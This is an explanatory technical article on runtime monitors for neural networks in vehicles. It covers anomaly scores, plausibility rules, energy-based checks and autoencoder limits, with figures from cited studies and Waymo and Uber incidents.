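# Anomaly detection as a runtime monitor for neural networks in vehicles, and its limits against implausible outputs

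## What do neural networks compute in a vehicle, and what does a runtime monitor watch?

A neural network is a program that learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules written by an engineer. During training, an algorithm adjusts the network's internal numbers (parameters) until its outputs on many examples (the training data) are close to the answers that people or instruments recorded. Vehicles use neural networks to find pedestrians, steer, and estimate quantities that no onboard sensor measures. A network returns an output for any input of the right format, however strange, and a wrong output can look correct.

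A runtime monitor is a component that runs alongside the network while the vehicle drives and either accepts each of the network's outputs or raises an alarm. Many runtime monitors use anomaly detection. They compute how far an input, an internal state or an output lies from what was normal during development, and raise the alarm when the distance is too large.

### Three kinds of network

A perception network turns sensor data into a description of the vehicle's surroundings, typically a list of objects. The data may be a camera image or a point cloud from a lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. *TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026) presents a monitor for one such network, CenterPoint, which takes in lidar points and returns a three-dimensional box for each car, pedestrian, bicycle or other road user it detects.

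Each entry in an object list usually has a box, a class label and a confidence score, which is meant to indicate how certain the detection is. Engineers set a cut-off, and the system drops every box that scores below it. A lower cut-off keeps more real objects on the list but also more false detections.

A robotaxi runs several of these steps in sequence. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes an encoder that fuses camera, lidar and radar data into objects and other features, and a decoder that uses these to predict what other road users will do and propose trajectories for the car. A separate onboard layer then checks the trajectories, so Waymo's cars already have a kind of runtime monitor.

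An end-to-end control network converts sensor data into driving commands without producing an object list. *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues, 2016) describes an early example from the chipmaker Nvidia, a network that turned one front-camera image into one steering command, 30 times a second. The command was 1/*r*, where *r* is the turning radius in metres. It is zero on a straight road, negative for a left turn and positive for a right turn. The team collected about 72 hours of human driving and used the driver's steering as the only training target, without labelling road edges or lanes.

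Tesla, Wayve and Waabi now build far larger systems on this principle, according to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026). In the same article, Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs onboard software at their competitor Waymo, says that purely end-to-end systems do not meet the company's safety bar. Waymo says the explicit objects and road elements in its own design make it possible to validate outputs during the drive. A network that emits only a steering command gives a monitor much less to check.

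Virtual sensors, the least visible of the three, are software that estimates a physical quantity from measurements of other quantities. In *Uncertainty-Aware Hybrid Machine Learning in Virtual Sensors for Vehicle Sideslip Angle Estimation*, Kalyanasundaram, Chandra Sekaran and colleagues (2025) estimated the sideslip angle, which is the angle between the direction a car points and the direction it moves. This angle matters for stability control. Their network takes nine of the car's existing signals (speed, steering-wheel position, yaw rate, lateral acceleration, brake pressure and the speeds of the four wheels) and outputs a single angle in degrees.

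Other virtual sensors estimate nitrogen oxide emissions, battery temperature, or a battery's state of health, which no physical sensor can measure. *A Scalable Multi-Task Model for Virtual Sensors* (2026), by researchers at Volkswagen and the Technical University of Munich, presents a single network that combines 16 virtual sensors and was trained on 287 hours of driving in an Audi e-tron.

What counts as a wrong output differs between these networks. A detector can miss an object, report one that isn't there, or give a real object the wrong class or size (Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan, 2023, *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)*). A predicted steering command or sideslip angle is always slightly off. For networks that produce such outputs, someone has to choose how large an error counts as a failure (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2025, *Safety Monitoring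 of Machine Learning Perception Functions*). Detectors need a similar threshold. Yatbaz and colleagues, for example, counted an object as missed if no box of the right class lay within three metres of it.

### Why the right answer is missing on the road

During development, engineers can compare each network's output with a reference. Annotators draw the correct boxes in the lidar data, and a human driver supplies the steering. To measure the sideslip angle, Kalyanasundaram and colleagues fitted their test car with an optical sensor that is too expensive for production vehicles. Customers' cars have no such references, and a car that could measure the right answer directly would hardly need the network.

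A monitor therefore has to rely on indirect signs instead of comparing the output with the truth. Cheng and colleagues sort these signs into four groups, according to whether the monitor compares the output with another sensor, with domain knowledge such as Newton's laws, or with the network's own earlier outputs, or examines the calculation that produced the output. The first three comparisons can show that an output is implausible, meaning that it conflicts with physics, earlier outputs, another sensor or the normal range of values. An implausible output may still be right, and the monitor misses any plausible error, meaning a wrong output that passes every check applied to it.

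A network's confidence score is an unreliable sign of error because it can be high when the network is wrong. Cheng and colleagues trained networks to recognise handwritten digits and then fed them 10,000 pictures of clothing. The networks labelled about 4,000 of the pictures as digits with a confidence of 0.95 or more. Yatbaz and colleagues note that when a detector misses an object, it may have produced no candidate box, which leaves no score to examine.

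### From input to output

A network consists of layers, each made up of many units called neurons. In the simplest design, a neuron takes the numbers from the previous layer, multiplies each by a parameter and adds the products. A common rule then replaces a negative sum with zero and leaves a positive sum unchanged. The result is the neuron's activation. The activations of each layer are the input to the next, and the last layer produces the network's output.

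Schotschneider, Pavlitska and Zöllner (2025), in *Runtime Safety Monitoring of Deep Neural Networks for Perception*, a survey of the field, sort monitors by where along this path they take their data:

```
sensor data --> early layers --> activations --> late layers --> output
     |                                |                            |
     +-----------------------> runtime monitor <-------------------+
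                                      |
                           accept or raise an alarm
```

At the input, a monitor might check whether an image is darker or blurrier than the training images. At the output, it might detect that a pedestrian flickers in and out of the object list from frame to frame. It can also watch the activations in between, which show how the network has processed the input so far. In an early example from Bojarski and colleagues, the activations in the first two layers of a steering network traced the outline of an unpaved road but were mostly noise when the camera faced a forest with no road. The network would have returned a steering command in both cases.

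Wherever it is placed, the monitor must reduce its data to one number, an anomaly score, which measures how far an input, an internal state or an output lies from what was normal in development. For one of the simpler scores they tried, Yatbaz and colleagues ran CenterPoint on training drives, kept the frames in which it missed nothing, and stored a summary of the activations for each. A new frame's score is the mean squared distance from its summary to the 50 most similar stored summaries. The monitor raises an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold that the engineers set in advance.

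Their own monitor, TRIM, replaces the distance with a small second network. This network was trained on labelled frames with and without a missed object, and it turns the activation summaries of four successive frames into a failure score between 0 and 1. Strictly speaking, this is failure prediction rather than anomaly detection, because the training included examples of failure, but the monitor still uses a score and a threshold.

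All the monitors that Schotschneider and colleagues survey leave the network unchanged, so a manufacturer can add or replace such a monitor without retraining the network or reopening its certification.

### Four outcomes of a monitor's decision

The network's output is right or wrong, and the monitor accepts it or raises an alarm. The table shows the name of each combination. The counts are calculated from the rates that Yatbaz and colleagues report for the best version of TRIM, at a threshold of 0.5, on 6,019 test frames from nuScenes, a public collection of recorded drives. The output for a frame is considered wrong here if CenterPoint missed at least one road user in the corridor ahead of the car.

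| | Network's output correct | Network's output wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Monitor accepts** | correct output in use (about 3,210 frames) | missed fault (about 310) |
| **Monitor raises an alarm** | false alarm (about 1,890) | caught fault (about 610) |

Monitor recall is the share of wrong outputs on which the monitor raises an alarm, which in the table is 610 of roughly 920, or 66%. The false-alarm rate is the share of correct outputs on which it raises an alarm, here 37%. Neither rate means much alone, since a monitor that always raises an alarm has perfect recall. Because correct frames far outnumber wrong ones, about three in four of the alarms in the table were false.

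Both rates change with the threshold, so researchers often report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which does not depend on the threshold. The AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen faulty case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen correct one. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. TRIM reached 0.704, and the distance to stored activations reached 0.617.

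The literature uses "false negative" both for an object that the detector fails to report (a missed object) and for a wrong output that the monitor accepts (a missed fault). Either can occur without the other. If CenterPoint overlooks a cyclist and the monitor raises an alarm, the detector has missed an object but the monitor has caught the fault. A fault can also be missed when no object is, for example if the detector reports a car on an empty road and the monitor accepts the output.

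### Where wrong outputs come from

Researchers have studied unfamiliar inputs more than any other source of error. An input is in-distribution if it comes from the same source of data as the training set, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it does not. Ferreira and colleagues give the example of a network trained on Cityscapes, a set of street scenes with no category for dogs. When a dog crosses the road, the network has no correct label to return. Fog or an overturned truck can have a similar effect, as can winter clothing on pedestrians if the network was trained only on pedestrians in summer.

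Manufacturers also define an operational design domain (ODD), which states the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which a system is meant to work. The training distribution can differ from the ODD because it depends on which data somebody collected. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) give an example from aviation in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*. They wrote down an ODD for a network that locates the runway during landing, and found that only about 64% of the 12,212 images in a public training set met the ODD's limits on the aircraft's position and attitude.

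Networks also fail on familiar inputs. On test drives with the same car and track as in training, the sideslip network of Kalyanasundaram and colleagues had an average error of 0.16° but a maximum error of 8.23°. The large errors clustered at high slip angles, which occur only at the limit of the car's grip and so make up a small part of any dataset. Dario and colleagues call the set of inputs on which a given network is correct its model scope. This set overlaps with the training distribution but differs from it, so an alarm for unfamiliar inputs is at best indirect evidence of an error.

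More rarely, an attacker deliberately alters an input so that the network gives a wrong output with high confidence, for instance by painting a road with black lines that the network mistakes for a lane, or by placing a printed patch in the camera's view.

Hardware faults can affect either the input or the calculation. A defective camera adds noise to the input, which a monitor may detect. A fault in the computing chip can corrupt the calculation even when the input is normal. Engineers call this silent data corruption, and Cheng and colleagues leave it to ISO 26262, the general safety standard for vehicle electronics.

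Research has covered these sources unevenly. A survey by Schotschneider and colleagues tabulates 16 methods from 2019 to 2024. Ten target unfamiliar inputs of some kind, one targets missed objects, and one targets silent data corruption. Half of the 16 were tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, collections of tiny pictures of digits and everyday things that have little in common with road scenes. The survey covers only perception, so the table does not include steering networks or virtual sensors.

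### Why testing and monitoring need each other

No test programme can cover everything a camera may record on public roads. Waymo, which has as much experience as anyone, counts more than 220 million fully autonomous miles up to the end of March 2026, with 94% fewer crashes causing serious or fatal injuries than human drivers had in the same areas (Waymo, 2026). In June the company nevertheless recalled almost 4,000 robotaxis because their software reportedly could not recognise construction zones and ramp closures on freeways (ABC7 Los Angeles, *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch*, 2026). At the end of November it issued two more recalls on a single day, together covering all 4,488 of its vehicles, after its robotaxis had entered closed freeway lanes and failed to stay stopped for police hand signals (Rivers, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same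 Day*, 2026).

These cases show that failures can surface long after release, but not that a monitor would have caught them. If the software mistook a closed ramp for an open one, it may have output an ordinary trajectory that a monitor could have accepted.

A monitor cannot replace testing either, since someone has to test the monitor itself on labelled data before release to measure its recall and false-alarm rate. An alarm also does not supply the right output, so the car still needs something safe to do. And a monitor catches only some of the detector's errors. CenterPoint was wrong on about 15% of the nuScenes test frames, and TRIM at the threshold above accepted a third of those, or about 5% of all frames. If better training and testing cut the detector's errors to a tenth, the same monitor with the same recall would leave about 0.5%. Yatbaz and colleagues accordingly present TRIM as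 a lightweight supervisory signal, not as a standalone safety mechanism.

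## What makes an output implausible?

*Real-Time Explainable Plausibility Verification for DNN-based Automotive Perception* (Keser, 2023) treats plausibility as the degree to which a network's outputs agree with established domain knowledge or expected behaviour. An output can be implausible in four ways, and a monitor needs different information to detect each.

| Meaning of "implausible" | Typical check | Information required |
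|---|---|---|
| Physically impossible | Calculate the size, speed or height above the road that the output implies, and compare it with a limit | Camera geometry, distance to the object, the limits |
| Inconsistent over time | Match each object with earlier frames and look for jumps, gaps and label changes | Earlier outputs, time between frames, the car's own motion |
| In conflict with another source | Compare the output with another sensor, a map or another network | A source that doesn't share the fault |
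| Statistically rare | Look up how often such a value occurred during development | A large set of labelled examples |

### Size, speed and rarity

Checking an object's size takes little more than school geometry. A camera's focal length, expressed in pixels, links the height of an object in the image to its real height and its distance:

height in image = focal length × real height ÷ distance

In an image from a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a person 1.7 m tall and 30 m away should appear about 57 pixels high. If the detector draws a box 200 pixels high around a person at that distance, the box implies a height of 200 × 30 ÷ 1,000 = 6 m.

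No person is 6 m tall, so the output must be wrong, but the check doesn't show which part. The box may be too large, or the "person" may be a figure on a billboard. The distance may also be wrong, since a person 1.7 m tall would fill 200 pixels at 8.5 m. In that case the pedestrian is real and much closer than reported, so deleting the box would be dangerous.

Speed can be checked in a similar way. An object that jumps 5 m between two frames at ten frames per second would be moving at 50 m/s, or 180 km/h, which is too fast for a pedestrian. The limit has to leave room for measurement noise, because a position error of half a metre in one frame can change the measured speed by 18 km/h. The monitor must also subtract the car's own motion. When two cars approach each other at 90 km/h each, the gap between them shrinks by 5 m every tenth of a second, even though both are driving normally.

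*WorldLens* (2025), a benchmark for AI-generated driving scenes, gives human annotators a longer list of physical violations. Objects should not teleport, duplicate themselves, float, sink into the road or pass through each other, and a distant object should not cover a nearer one. Most of these rules can also be applied to a detector's object list. The exceptions include the rule that shadows and reflections should change smoothly, because an object list contains neither.

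Conflicts between sources often involve two sensors, for example when a lidar network detects a car where the camera network detects none. Two outputs of the same model can also conflict. Vision-language-action models, a recent type of driving model, output written reasoning along with a planned path. The monitor in *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) raises an alarm when the two disagree, for example if the text describes a stop but the path continues straight on. Such a model may replan every 100 ms and correct an inconsistent plan before the car has followed much of it, so the researchers also tried combining five successive verdicts, spanning 0.4 seconds. The different ways of combining them traded recall against precision, the share of alarms that are justified.

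Rarity is weaker evidence than the other three conflicts, because a rare output can still be correct. *Finding Label and Model Errors in Perception Data With Learned Observation Assertions* (Kang, Arechiga and colleagues, 2022) presents Fixy, a tool that learns from labelled recordings how common each box volume and speed is for each class of road user. Fixy can then rate a speed of 30 mph as likely and 300 mph as unlikely without an engineer having to choose a limit.

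### Implausible does not mean wrong

Plausibility and correctness are separate properties, so there are four combinations:

| | Output right | Output wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Plausible** | A pedestrian 1.7 m tall, reported at 30 m in a 57-pixel box | A life-size figure on a bus-stop poster, reported as a pedestrian |
| **Implausible** | A pickup truck, reported as moving in a direction it isn't facing, because a tow truck is pulling it backwards at an angle | A traffic light, reported as a van far too small for its place in the image |

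A plausibility check sorts outputs by whether they are plausible, although a monitor is meant to sort them by whether they are correct. It therefore accepts the output for the poster, which is wrong but plausible, and raises a false alarm over the output for the pickup, which is correct but implausible.

The pickup is a real case from Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024). On 11 December 2023 in Phoenix, a tow truck was pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle, so that the pickup stuck out into the next lane. A Waymo robotaxi hit the pickup. The tow truck drove on, and a few minutes later a second robotaxi hit the same pickup. Nobody was hurt, and the company considers the configuration exceptionally rare. Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) attributes the collisions to a "persistent orientation mismatch" between the two trucks, which led the software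 to mispredict where the pickup would go.

A rule that vehicles travel roughly the way they point would have flagged a correct detection of that pickup. This would strictly have been a false alarm, but it might have been useful, since the prediction based on the detection was about to go wrong. The faulty prediction may have looked ordinary, because a pickup that drives off in the direction it faces breaks no rule.

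### An empty list passes every rule

Most of the checks above require every object on the list to meet a condition, such as a height below 2.1 m or a speed below the limit. A list without any objects satisfies all such rules. If the detector overlooks a pedestrian on an otherwise deserted road, its output is an empty list, and the monitor has no box whose size, position or speed it could test. On a busy road, twelve correctly reported cars pass the checks, and the pedestrian missing from the list doesn't affect the result.

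Keser likewise concludes that any verifier triggered only by the network's detections can find falsely reported objects but not missed ones. Requiring at least one object per frame wouldn't help, because empty roads are common. To catch a missed pedestrian, a monitor needs evidence from outside the current list of detections, such as an earlier frame in which the detector reported her, a second sensor, or the network's internal activations.

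### An energy-based check, step by step

*Plausibility Verification For 3D Object Detectors Using Energy-Based Optimization* (Vivekanandan, Maier and Zöllner, 2022) describes a monitor that combines several kinds of check to detect falsely reported cars. The monitored network, MonoRUn, predicts three-dimensional boxes from a single camera image. For each box, the monitor uses the lidar points and the camera image to calculate four "energies". Each energy is an anomaly score that measures how poorly the box fits one piece of prior knowledge, with zero meaning a perfect fit.

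- *Height over ground:* cars stand on the road. The monitor fits a plane to the ground, measures the gap between the plane and the underside of the box, and squares it. A box that hovers 1 m above the road has an energy of 1, and one that hovers 20 cm above it has 0.04.
- *Rotation:* cars stand on all four wheels, so the vertical axis of the box should be perpendicular to the road. The energy is (1 − cos θ)², where θ is the angle by which the axis is off. A tilt of 10° gives only 0.0002, and a car on its side gives 1.
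- *Chamfer distance:* cars come in a limited range of shapes. From computer models of cars, the team derived an average shape and five numbers that vary it. The energy is essentially the mean squared distance between the lidar points in the box and the surface of this model car, with a correction that limits the influence of stray points.
- *Silhouette:* the model car, projected into the camera image, should cover the pixels that a second network, Mask R-CNN, assigns to the object. The energy is the average disagreement per pixel.

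The total energy is a weighted sum:

E = α₀·E(silhouette) + α₁·E(Chamfer) + α₂·E(height) + α₃·E(rotation)

The four energies have no common scale, so their weights matter a good deal. The 10° tilt shows that the rotation energy needs a large weight to have any influence.

The monitor first runs the tests that need little computation. It considers only boxes up to 30 m ahead or behind and 15 m to either side. It rejects a box immediately if the dimensions are wrong for a car, the box contains too few lidar points, Mask R-CNN found no matching object, or the height and rotation tests give an energy above 0.5.

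For each remaining box, an optimisation algorithm moves, turns and reshapes the model car until the total energy reaches a minimum. It adjusts three numbers for position, four for orientation and five for shape. The Chamfer distance has the largest weight at this stage (10, compared with 5 for each of the two ground energies and 0.5 for the silhouette), so the model car moves towards the lidar points.

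When MonoRUn mistakes a truck for a car, the monitor can miss the error, because the algorithm may find a position and shape in which the model car happens to fit the truck's lidar points. The monitor therefore runs a second optimisation with much more weight on the ground conditions. The Chamfer energy hardly changes for a real car, which already stands on the road, but it rises if the model car fitted a truck only by accident, because pushing it onto the road makes the fit worse. The monitor rejects the box if this final energy is above 0.5. The team chose the threshold on a mixture of correct boxes and boxes that they had shifted at random, some of them into the air.

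On KITTI, a public collection of recorded drives, the monitor significantly reduced the number of falsely reported cars. Vivekanandan and colleagues chart the effect using average precision, a standard detector score that combines precision and recall, and describe the margin over MonoRUn alone as wide. Some of that margin must come from the extra information, since MonoRUn uses only a single image and the monitor also uses lidar and a second network. The monitor also rejected some real cars because of lidar noise or distortion from motion.

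Speed is the bigger obstacle. The optimisation took 680 ms per box on an ordinary desktop processor, so ten cars would take almost seven seconds, while a car travelling at 50 km/h covers the monitor's 30 m range in just over two seconds. Fitting the shape takes up 70% of the processing time, and the team expects a graphics processor to shorten it considerably.

A recent radar monitor also checks a box by comparing the measurement it should produce with the actual one, but uses a faster, formula-based model. *Physics-Based Plausibility Assessment of AI-Predicted Vehicle Parameters for Automotive Radar* (Engert, Zaumseil and Brandmeier, 2026) applies it to a network that estimates a nearby car's position, size and heading from one radar measurement. The monitor calculates the echo that a car in the estimated position should produce, accounting for which sides face the sensor, how strongly they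 reflect, and how the rotating wheels spread the measured speeds. It then rotates the box in 1° steps, up to 10° either way, and keeps the heading at which the expected echo best matches the measured one. Over 1,192 frames, this reduced the share of headings off by 5° or more from 23.7% to 15.9%, and the mean error from 3.5° to 2.8°.

All of these frames show one test vehicle in an indoor hall, recorded by a stationary radar, and the researchers had tuned the model to that radar. The physics is also only approximate. When Engert and colleagues started from the true heading, their software still turned the box by 3.35° on average, so it must make some good estimates worse. The search ends at 10°, so it can't correct the heading of a car that the network has reported back to front.

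### Rules for disappearing objects, labels, size and position

Most plausibility checks are much simpler. Kang, Raghavan and colleagues (2020), in *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models*, proposed writing them as short functions, which they named model assertions. An assertion takes a network's recent inputs and outputs and returns a severity score, with zero meaning no objection. They tested four on road scenes:

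- *Flicker:* an object disappears and returns within *T* seconds.
- *Appear:* an object shows up for less than *T* seconds.
- *Multibox:* three boxes overlap more than three real vehicles could.
- *Agree:* a box from the lidar network matches no box from the camera network.

Each assertion took at most 60 lines of code. The team checked 50 random alarms from each by hand. The network was wrong in 96% of the flicker alarms, 88% of the appear alarms, 100% of the multibox alarms and 98% of the agree alarms. Some of the errors were in boxes with higher confidence than about 94% of all boxes, so a monitor that flagged only low-confidence boxes would have accepted them.

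These percentages measure precision. Recall is unknown because Kang and colleagues didn't count the errors that set off no assertion. The flicker and appear alarms came from fixed street camera footage. The team left both rules out of its test on nuScenes, which has two frames per second, too few to distinguish a flickering detection from a car that has driven past.

Changes in an object's label are another warning sign. In March 2018, an Uber test vehicle in Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman who was crossing the road. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigated the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The software detected her nearly six seconds before the impact. It then switched between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object but never classified her as a pedestrian (Streetsblog, 2019), and it failed to predict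 that her path would cross the car's lane (Fortune, 2019). An object can't change from a vehicle into a bicycle, so a rule against label changes could have raised an alarm even though none of the labels was right. Whether the alarm would have saved her depends on how the car responded to it.

Standard tracking software matches only objects of the same class, so if the detector relabels a car as a van, the tracker registers a car vanishing and a van appearing rather than a label change. *Monitoring Object Detection Abnormalities via Data-Label and Post-Algorithm Abstractions* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) avoids this problem by matching the boxes between frames with their labels hidden, then comparing the labels.

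The monitor checks size and position against a dictionary built from the labels in eleven KITTI drives. For each of 54 regions of the image, the dictionary records the smallest and largest box of each class. The monitor raises an alarm if a pedestrian appears in a region where the dictionary has none, or if a van is smaller than any van recorded in its region. This check caught the traffic light that the detector had reported as a van.

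Chen and colleagues tested the rules by altering correct labels at random and counting how many of the alterations the monitor caught. They also ran the monitor on the output of a real detector, Faster R-CNN, over five drives and checked the alarms by hand. The right-hand columns below give totals for the five drives.

| Rule | Artificial errors caught | Alarms on real detections | False alarms among them |
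|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual position | 27 of 34 | 4 | 0 |
| Unusual size | 47 of 50 | 50 | 8 |
| Disappearing object | 109 of 112 | 565 | 79 |
| Label change | 180 of 180 | 167 | 14 |

About one alarm in eight on the real detector was false. The high catch rates in the second column apply only to random alterations, which tend to be cruder than a detector's own mistakes. The test on real detections doesn't show how many errors the monitor missed. Most of the alarms concerned objects that had disappeared. The rule that raises these alarms is the only one of the four that can reveal a missed pedestrian, and it can do so only if the detector reported her in the previous frame.

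A dictionary's quality depends on the labels used to build it. Chen and colleagues blame the weaker result for position on the lack of variety in the eleven drives. Wrong labels also cause errors. A single oversized box permanently widens the permitted range, and if annotators overlook the only pedestrians in a region, the monitor will flag the next one detected there. Such mistakes are common. Kang and colleagues (2022) found labelling errors in 32 of 46 scenes from a public dataset released by the ride-hailing company Lyft.

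Their tool Fixy replaces the hard limits with learned frequencies, which makes it less sensitive to a single bad label. To test whether Fixy finds errors that the flicker, appear and multibox assertions miss, they removed all the detector errors those assertions had caught and used Fixy to rank what was left. Of its top ten candidates per scene, 82% were real errors, compared with 42% when they picked boxes by low confidence. One was a truck whose boxes overlapped from frame to frame but changed in an unlikely way. The flicker assertion missed this error because the truck never vanished. However, Fixy is an auditing tool that ranks recorded data for people to inspect, and it has no threshold for raising an alarm on the road.

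Consistency over time can also expose deliberate attacks. *Temporal Consistency Checks to Detect LiDAR Spoofing Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2021) describes a monitor that predicts where objects should be from their earlier motion and compares this with the detector's output. It detected fake cars in lidar data with 91% recall, at 41 frames per second. PercepGuard, which *Fight Fire with Fire* (2023) used for comparison, infers an object's class from how its box moves and changes, and raises an alarm if the detector's label is different. For example, if an attacker disguises a car as a pedestrian, PercepGuard can still recognize it as a car from its motion.

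### What rules do well, and where they fail

The main advantage of a written rule is that people can read it. An engineer can see why a 6 m pedestrian set off an alarm, dispute the limit and change it, which is much harder with a learned score. Engineers can also prove that a rule checker meets its specification. The survey *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025) describes traffic-rule checkers by Rizaldi and colleagues whose monitoring logic has such a proof, so programming errors in it cannot cause missed violations. Most practical systems use simpler checks, such as continuously comparing speed and following distance with fixed limits.

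The proof covers the checker but not the data it receives. If the detector has missed the car in front, even a correct check of the following distance will find nothing wrong. The proof also doesn't show that the engineers chose the right rules. Cheng and colleagues concede that a formal specification for perception usually captures only some of the important safety conditions. Expressive rules can also be slow to check. PerceMon, a monitor for rules about how objects move and relate to each other over time, slows down rapidly as the number of objects in a frame grows.

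Rules that depend on several frames also delay the alarm. A car at 50 km/h travels another 5.6 m while the monitor waits 0.4 seconds to see whether an inconsistency persists, but a monitor that doesn't wait reacts to every momentary glitch.

Rare but real events cause false alarms, and adding exceptions doesn't fully solve the problem. Engineers could exempt towed vehicles from the direction-of-travel rule, but the monitor would then have to recognise tow trucks and would accept a wrong heading for any vehicle behind one. An attacker can also exploit the limits by inserting a fake car that moves smoothly from frame to frame. The temporal-consistency monitor for lidar was not tested against this kind of attack.

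A monitor misses errors that stay within its limits, and the limits are often wide. Suppose a monitor accepts pedestrians between 1.0 and 2.1 m tall, and the network correctly draws a box 57 pixels high around someone 1.7 m tall who is standing 30 m away. The network could report any distance from about 18 to 37 m without making the implied height unacceptable. Raising the minimum height to 1.5 m would narrow this range to between 26 and 37 m, but would cause a false alarm for almost every young child.

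## How does a monitor recognise an unfamiliar input?

An input monitor gives sensor data an anomaly score, which measures how unfamiliar the input is. Unlike a plausibility check, it doesn't need an output to test. It examines only the sensor data, so it works the same way with a pedestrian detector, a steering network or a supplier's network whose internals the carmaker can't access.

Dario and colleagues distinguish two kinds of unfamiliarity. In a covariate shift, the scene looks different because of the weather, the lighting or the camera, as when fog covers an ordinary street. In a semantic shift, the scene contains something new, such as a class of object absent from the training data. A sofa on a clear motorway could be an example. Simple monitors detect fog far more easily than a distant sofa, because fog changes almost every pixel in the image and the sofa may change one in a thousand.

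### Ranges of image statistics

The simplest input monitors compute a few statistics from each image and check whether they lie within the range found in training. These might be brightness, contrast, colour saturation and the amount of edges, meaning sharp transitions between light and dark. Dario and colleagues mention the first two as ways to define an ODD in terms of the image itself. For each statistic, the monitor learns an interval from the training images. An interval from the 0.5th to the 99.5th percentile, for example, leaves out the most extreme 1% of those images. The monitor raises an alarm when any statistic falls outside its interval.

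Checking image statistics against intervals takes very little computation, and an engineer can see which statistic caused an alarm. However, each extra statistic can add false alarms. If four intervals each exclude 1% of ordinary images, between 1% and 4% of ordinary images will set off an alarm, depending on how much the excluded images overlap.

Checking each number separately also lets unusual combinations through. Suppose the bright training images have many edges and the dark ones have few. An image of sunlit fog is bright and has few edges, a combination absent from the training images, yet both numbers are within their intervals. The sofa on the motorway hardly changes any of the four numbers.

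### Compressing and rebuilding the image

An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses its input and then tries to rebuild it. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers. One half of the network, the encoder *g*, might reduce these to 1,024 numbers, and the other half, the decoder *h*, turns them back into a full image. Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable*, give the usual measure of the rebuilding error, which is the mean squared difference between the original and the rebuilt image:

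L(x) = (1/n) · Σ (xⱼ − x̂ⱼ)², where x̂ = h(g(x))

Here *n* is the number of values in the image, and the sum runs over all of them. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to minimise the average of L over the training images. It needs no labels because each image is its own target. On the road, the monitor uses the value of L for each new image as the anomaly score.

The compressed version holds less than 1% as many numbers as the original, so the autoencoder has to rely on regularities in the training images, such as grey road at the bottom and sky at the top. The hope is that it will reconstruct an image without these regularities poorly, giving that image a high score.

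The review *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) finds that many researchers use autoencoders for runtime monitoring. One example is SMIRK, a research prototype of a pedestrian emergency braking system. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) presents a design in which an autoencoder and a rule engine run alongside the pedestrian detector. The rule engine handles conditions such as "pedestrians do not fly in the air". According to *Exploring the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI* (2021), if an image appears highly anomalous, the system disregards the detector's output and asks the driver to take over.

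In early tests, reported in *Towards Structured Evaluation of Deep Neural Network Supervisors* (2019), Henriksson, Berger and colleagues trained a variational autoencoder on about 8,000 simulated images of a sunny motorway. The encoder in this type of network produces a range of likely compressed versions of an image instead of a single one. They then tested the autoencoder on new sunny images, the same images with fog added, and 488 images of city streets. The AUROC was 1 for both the fog and the city, so every unfamiliar image scored higher than every familiar one.

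The team pointed out that these two perfect results were not equally good, because the scores for city streets lay much closer to the normal scores than those for fog did. The AUROC doesn't show this difference, so the team proposed judging monitors by seven metrics. In a second example, using two general collections of small pictures, a monitor based on the network's confidence reached an AUROC of 0.857 but caught only 28% of the unfamiliar pictures at a false-alarm rate of 5%. It would have had to reject about 77% of all pictures to bring the error rate on accepted pictures back to what it was without unfamiliar ones.

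Henriksson and colleagues also question using one neural network to supervise another, since the monitor may be as hard to verify as the network it monitors. They note, however, that redundancy between independently built components is common in safety engineering.

### Why autoencoders rebuild some unfamiliar images well

An autoencoder is trained to rebuild familiar images, but the training objective does not penalise it for rebuilding other images too. Bouman and Heskes illustrate the problem with data points that each consist of two equal numbers, comparable to two-pixel images in which both pixels have the same brightness.

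An autoencoder can compress a two-pixel image to one number, the average of the two pixels, and rebuild it by writing that number twice. If the training images range from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the unfamiliar image (0.2, 0.8) comes back as (0.5, 0.5) and scores 0.09. But (100, 100) comes back as (100, 100) and scores zero, although it lies far from anything in the training data.

The same thing happens in any linear autoencoder, meaning one that only multiplies and adds. With centred data, a fully trained one rebuilds x as x·V·Vᵀ, where the columns of V are the *d* main directions in which the training data vary. These columns have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other, so Vᵀ·V is the identity matrix. Now take any list *c* of *d* numbers and construct the input a = c·Vᵀ. The autoencoder returns

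a·V·Vᵀ = c·Vᵀ·V·Vᵀ = c·Vᵀ = a

and the score is zero. Since *c* can be as large as one likes, *a* can be as far from the training data as one likes.

Practical autoencoders are not linear, but Bouman and Heskes found the same failure in small non-linear ones and in experiments with real images. Autoencoders can also rebuild inputs that lie in the gap between two groups of training data. Checking the compressed numbers for anomalies instead doesn't reliably solve the problem, because an anomaly can be compressed to almost the same numbers as a normal input.

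Pixel values have an upper limit, so a camera image can't be extreme in the way that the point (100, 100) is. The more likely problem on the road is an unusual arrangement of ordinary parts. A sofa has edges and smooth surfaces, as cars and houses do, so an autoencoder that reconstructs cars and houses well may also reconstruct the sofa well.

Even if it reconstructs the sofa poorly, averaging over the whole image dilutes the error. If an object fills 1% of the image and its pixels have ten times the usual squared error, the score rises by only 9%.

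### From a score to a calibrated alarm

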